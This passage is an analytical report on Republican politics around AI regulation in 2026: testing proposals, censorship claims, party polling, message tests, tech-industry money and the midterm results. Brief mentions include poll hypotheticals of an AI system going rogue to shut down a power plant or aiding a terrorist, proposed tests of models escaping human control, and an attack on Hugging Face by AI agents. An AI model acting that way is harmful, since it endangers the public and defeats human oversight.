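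The loss would be smaller than it looks, however, because a developer can train its next model while the current one is under review. If every American model came out 30 days later, the lead would shrink by 30 days once, not with each new model. Releasing a model also gives foreign users, including hostile ones, a chance to use or copy its capabilities. Holding back a model that can break into power grids while grid operators fix their security flaws might well help the United States against China. A legal deadline, after which a model counts as approved unless officials object, would address much of Sacks's worry about delay, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks officials should never be able to object.

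Humans First has tried to compete on the same issue. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Like Bannon's quarantine, these measures are meant to slow China down, and Republicans could adopt them without also adopting the tests.

Sacks's worry about a future administration is harder to answer than his worry about speed. It resembles Jon Askonas's fear of a political framework with power over whoever builds AI, and the government's punishment of Anthropic for limiting how its AI could be used suggests that the worry is reasonable. If the same officials had also held a veto over Anthropic's next model, refusing them would have hurt the company far more. The populists' best reply is that the government already has such power,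 through export law and phone calls, and that a statute could narrow it by specifying which dangers officials may consider and letting companies go to court, though the kind of executive order the populists asked for would do neither.

### What became of the censorship charge

Censorship was a minor theme in the 2026 dispute. Sacks used the word against Humans First in March. His reported arguments against the May draft were about licensing and delay, and in June he talked about China. Trump's September posts compared AI doom to old scandals without mentioning speech, and Johnson blamed the election season. "Woke" AI had become a separate subject with its own executive order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) lists the "woke" AI order among Trump's earlier ones and calls the June order the first to give Washington a role in assessing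 the security of advanced models in advance.

The narrow scope of the tests probably helped, because it is hard to accuse the NSA of policing opinions when it is measuring whether a model can hack into a bank. "Doomer" has also largely replaced "censorship" as the label by which Republicans recognize which side a proposal comes from. When Sacks did allege censorship, he targeted the donors and founders of Humans First more than any clause the group had written, so better drafting would not have spared it the attack.

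A less encouraging explanation for the quiet may be that Republicans controlled the agencies in 2026, and people seldom fear censorship by their own side. A Democratic president with the power to approve models could quickly revive the censorship complaint. Besides its ban on partisan pressure over content, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress if an agency tried to censor an AI platform. Both safeguards are compatible with testing models for bioweapons risks, and a supporter of government approval could copy them into a bill almost word for word.

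## What Republican voters think, and what the 2026 elections showed

Republican voters were more willing to regulate AI in 2026 than most of the Republicans they had elected. A majority thought AI was developing too fast, and in one poll of the party's voters 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release. But voters can tell a pollster they support regulation without caring much about it. A party has reason to change course when voters rank an issue above others or vote against a candidate over it, and there is much less evidence about either.

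### How worried Republicans are

In late September, about ten days after Trump had called the danger a hoax, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked adults nationwide whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. These answers suggest that Humans First chose well when it concentrated on misuse in its May letter to Trump.

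Other pollsters published results by party. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked in July how risky AI was for society. In June, Narrative Strategies gave 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns and let them pick several. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI around the start of June. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 and 2026 answers by ideology instead of party.

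| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | YouGov, May–June |
| AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% | Labow, September |
| Concerned about humans losing control of powerful AI | 50% | 44% | Narrative Strategies, June |
| Concerned about misinformation, scams or fake content | 58% | 61% | Narrative Strategies, June |
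| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 44% (conservatives) | 61% (liberals) | YouGov, 2026 |

Until the summer the parties looked much alike. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) began a study by observing that AI had "not become a strongly polarizing political issue" in advanced democracies. The gap between the parties on speed was five points around the start of June and 22 by September. The two figures come from different firms with different panels, so some of the change may come from method. But YouGov's comparison also shows a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. Three years later, liberal concern had risen by 19 points and conservative concern had not changed.

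Conservatives might be following Trump, or liberals might have come to distrust a technology whose richest owners sided with him. The polling doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, if fear of AI comes to look like a Democratic attitude, Republicans may reject a testing bill for that reason alone, even if its drafters carefully avoid restricting speech.

The Narrative Strategies poll is more encouraging. Half of Republicans chose loss of control as a concern, a large share for a danger that had hardly come up in the fight over the moratorium. They chose it more often than any other concern except misinformation, and slightly more often than jobs (47%) or children's use of AI (46%). The share was six points higher than among Democrats, but with about 460 voters from each party, that difference could easily be chance.

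Republican voters' most common concern was misinformation, the subject that had made Republican leaders so suspicious of federal safety offices. But the pollsters put misinformation in the same item as scams and fake content, so someone could choose it out of fear of a phone call in a grandson's cloned voice, without wanting officials to police opinions about vaccines. Only 34% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats were worried about "bias, errors, or unfair treatment." That item also combines several concerns, but the result gives little sign that Republican voters share their leaders' preoccupation with "woke" AI.

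### Testing, state laws and China

The 79% figure for pre-release testing comes from a poll the Future of Life Institute published on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump cancelled the signing of his testing order. Kahn reports that 87% of the Republican voters surveyed also wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had an interest in the result.

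More people would let the government block a model than test one, even though blocking is the stronger power. The wording probably explains this, because a model that "poses a national security threat" is dangerous by definition and few people would want it released. In practice, officials would have to decide whether a model was dangerous, perhaps on uncertain evidence, and the companies would disagree. The questions, as Kahn describes them, don't mention delay, competition with China or the chance that officials might abuse the power.

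Quinnipiac asked about making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% of adults were in favour and 9% against. Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves Republicans, so even if every opponent were a Republican, little more than a third of Republicans would be opposed. The day before Quinnipiac published the poll, Trump had announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

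Poll results on state AI laws depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. In December 2025, the month Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The two results are compatible, because a voter can prefer Congress and still object to a federal ban on state laws. The president's low share is a problem for Steve Bannon and Humans First, who both wanted Trump to act by executive order.

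Confidence in federal regulators seems to depend on who appoints them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Republicans had previously doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Democrats did, but by February 2026 Democrats doubted it more. Republicans who told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted government testing were therefore picturing tests by Trump's officials. Some of that support would probably disappear under a Democratic president.

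Competition with China divides Republicans from Democrats more than it divides Republicans from each other. In the December Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Most Republicans preferred careful development, though they were more likely than Democrats to prefer moving fast. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when the firm posed a starker choice in April, a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

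In May, 77% of Republicans told Fox News (2026) that protecting the public interest should come first, only six points fewer than Democrats. But six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate its rules with other countries. Republican voters are thus closer to Bannon's proposal to cut China off from American technology than to Bernie Sanders's proposal for a treaty.

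### How much they care

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction (25% of the sample) left AI out of their top two, and about 2% of the sample included it.

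"Don't care" is a little unfair, because people may leave an issue off their list when they see nothing a politician could do about it. The poll also predates the attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings from AI companies' staff in September. But even if the 2% had tripled by November, the group would have been small, and only some of them would have been Republicans.

People care more about what AI does to their own lives. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Minnesota truck driver said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night. Electricity may matter even more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In the same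 poll, 37% would have supported a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 to the monthly bill and to 12% if it added $50. Quinnipiac found that opposition to a data centre in people's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. Josh Hawley's call in November for a halt to new data centres fits these figures far better than his testing bill does.

Republicans may not dislike AI itself as much as Bannon's broadcasts suggest. In April, Fox News (2026) listed some of the groups most responsible for pessimism about AI. The list included independents, 64% of whom viewed AI unfavourably, and Democrats, at 61%, but not Republicans. Voters can like a technology and still want it tested, as most people do with aircraft, but such voters are unlikely to lead a revolt over it.

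Neither party had won the public's trust on the issue, although the size of the Democrats' advantage varied from poll to poll.

| Poll | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September | 23% | 21% | 39% trusted neither |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 13%, volunteered |

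Much of the variation between polls comes from the answers they offered. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party. Among Republicans, 84% picked their own and 13% picked the Democrats. When AP-NORC let people say that neither party could be trusted, that was the most common answer. Earlier in the year, an NBC News survey covered by The Washington Times (2026) found that 33% of voters considered both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. Even Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found a significant Democratic advantage in September (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). Together, the polls suggest that few voters had a settled opinion about which party to trust, and that those who did were moving towards the Democrats.

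### Would it change a vote?

Toscano and Stone tried to measure this with an experiment. They told each respondent about one candidate for Congress in their district, a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions on AI: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone assigned the combinations of party and position at random, so differences between the groups show the effect of the position.

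Trump voters favoured Republicans who wanted companies to pay for harm to children. Their reaction to a Republican candidate who supported preemption was close to neutral nationally, but they turned against such a candidate in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. Toscano and Stone call this penalty "large" but give no figure in their text. In Democratic-leaning states, Trump voters favoured the candidate who supported preemption, perhaps because Democrats had written the state laws at stake there.

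The penalty is probably smaller than it looks. The two researchers concede that what people say about switching their vote should be taken with "a grain of salt". Respondents who hear a single fact about a candidate will react to it, but real voters also know the candidate's party, record and view of Trump. A conservative in Louisiana who dislikes preemption is still unlikely to vote for a Democrat because of it. Such a voter could punish a Republican for supporting it in a primary, but nobody in the experiment had to choose between two Republicans. None of the candidates took a position on catastrophic risk either.

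The survey's other questions on catastrophic risk had better results for safety advocates. About 69% of voters supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was about the same when a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%), but much lower for wrong answers to a student's questions (43%). In the states surveyed in depth, five of which were Republican, support for penalties over catastrophes was generally higher than the national average. Hawley's argument that an AI agent is a product, and that its maker should pay for the damage it causes, seems likely to appeal to these voters.

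Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The figure doesn't measure how many of those voters would give up anything else they wanted from a candidate.

### Which arguments persuade

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of arguments, but it comes from people who work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

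Jobs came first and children did nearly as well, with little difference between the three messages about them. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second-last for most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly overall but did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Separating these two kinds of catastrophic risk is useful for anyone making the case to conservatives, because a terrorist with a pathogen fits a security-minded voter's view of the world in a way that human extinction doesn't.

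The method only ranks messages against each other, so the scores don't measure how many points any message would add to support for a law, and even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. The test took place nine months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and an argument that sounded like science fiction in 2025 might do better after a real example.

Later work suggests that the order of the arguments matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The account that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and these don't show whether the last part persuaded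 anyone or whether the first part already had.

Toscano and Stone also asked voters about quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". David Sacks's call to cut red tape and build as much as possible got 35%, and Marc Andreessen's praise of AI as a moral obligation got 32%. Pope Leo XIV's request that AI's builders "cultivate moral discernment" got more agreement than any of these, at 60%, but it is also harder to disagree with. Hiding the names made it easier to compare the words, but the results can't show whether Republicans trust a warning more when it comes from Hawley or a pastor than from a scientist.

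### An experiment on speech

None of these studies tests how speech policy affects support for AI regulation, so they can't show whether Republicans would support a catastrophic-risk law more if it had nothing to do with misinformation or bias, or whether calling such a law censorship would turn them against it.

A suitable experiment would show Republican voters a short description of a bill to test whether frontier models could help with weapons or escape human control. Each respondent would be randomly assigned a version with only those tests, one that also forbade officials to judge lawful opinions, or one that extended the tests to misinformation and bias. The experiment would also randomly vary whether the sponsor was Hawley or a Democrat known from the fights over social media, and whether respondents then read a critic calling the bill censorship. These variations would cover a law's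 text, its coalition and how the public sees it. Afterwards, respondents would say whether they supported the bill, rank it against bills on electricity and immigration, and choose between two Republican primary candidates who disagreed about it.

The most important result would be how much support each version lost after the attack. Suppose support fell from 60% to 40% for the version with misinformation, but only from 70% to 65% for the version with the safeguard. Careful drafting would then have reduced the loss by 15 points. If both versions lost 20 points, the wording would not have protected the bill, and advocates should worry more about who was sponsoring it.

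Such a study would have to be large. To reliably detect a five-point difference in support between two versions, researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans for each. To detect a five-point difference in the damage the attack does, they would need about 3,100 in each of four groups, or about 12,500 in all. An ordinary national poll includes a few hundred Republicans, but Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in three countries, so a well-funded team could run a study of this size.

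### The money

The technology industry had prepared for the elections more than a year ahead. On 26 August 2025 a group that included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to two new super PACs that would target politicians sceptical of AI, according to Woolf. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The widely circulated figure of more than $100 million was for only one of the two, Leading the Future, so $200 million is the better total for both. That total is the amount pledged, which may differ from what they eventually spent.

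Supporters of regulation raised money too. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up a network called Public First to back candidates from both parties who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, a tenth of what the other side had pledged. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get the rules it wanted, so a Republican candidate who took Public First's help could expect to be criticised for it.

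A super PAC's win rate is poor evidence of what voters think about AI. A super PAC that backs safe incumbents will win most of its races whatever it stands for, and it can attack an AI sceptic with advertisements about taxes or immigration. The threat of spending may also affect legislators more than the spending itself. A member of Congress who expects a few million dollars of hostile advertising may drop a bill before any of it airs, and election results would not show this.

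### Tennessee and the November result

Four Republican senators opposed the moratorium most strongly in 2025, and only one of them, Marsha Blackburn, was on a ballot in 2026. Tennessee Republicans nominated her for governor despite her record on AI, and she won in November. Her victory is consistent with Toscano and Stone's finding that Republican voters in states like Tennessee dislike preemption, and it shows that a Republican could oppose the AI companies and still win. It isn't evidence that opposing them won her votes, because she was already a sitting senator known across the state, and her best-known positions on AI concerned children and musicians.

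Nationally, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI was "rarely the headline issue" in the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Five weeks before the vote, a Quinnipiac poll found the Democrats ahead by 51% to 39% in the race for the House, and only 34% of voters approved of Trump's performance as president. The Democrats led on all seven issues in the poll, by 24 points on health care, 13 on both AI and the cost of living, 6 on the economy and 3 on immigration. Their lead even on immigration, usually a Republican strength, suggests that they were benefiting from a general dislike of the Republicans. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, close to his overall rating in the Quinnipiac poll, so many people were probably judging him on AI as they judged him on everything else.

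A rough calculation shows how much AI could have contributed. If the 6% who ranked it among their top two issues in the early summer still did so in November, and a fifth of them switched from Republican to Democrat because of it, 1.2% of voters would have switched. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 2.4 points. That could decide a close Senate race, but it is only a fifth of the Democrats' 12-point lead. The assumed switching rate is also generous, because many people who care about AI already vote for the Democrats.

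Data centres make the result even harder to interpret. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres featured prominently in several major races, and Claims Journal described many candidates in both parties running against the expansion of AI. A voter angry about a power bill might tell one pollster that the problem was the cost of living and another that it was AI. If that voter backed a candidate who opposed a data centre, the vote would not be evidence of support for testing frontier models, or even for slowing AI down outside the voter's area.

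Investors did treat the election as important for AI. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after it, according to Smith. But investors were reacting to what a Democratic Congress might do, so the losses don't show why people voted for one. The more lasting effect for Republicans may be on which Republicans remain in Congress. A party that loses its majority usually loses its members from closely divided places, so those who remain will come more often from strongly Republican states. According to Toscano and Stone, that is where conservative voters most dislike candidates who want to override state AI laws.
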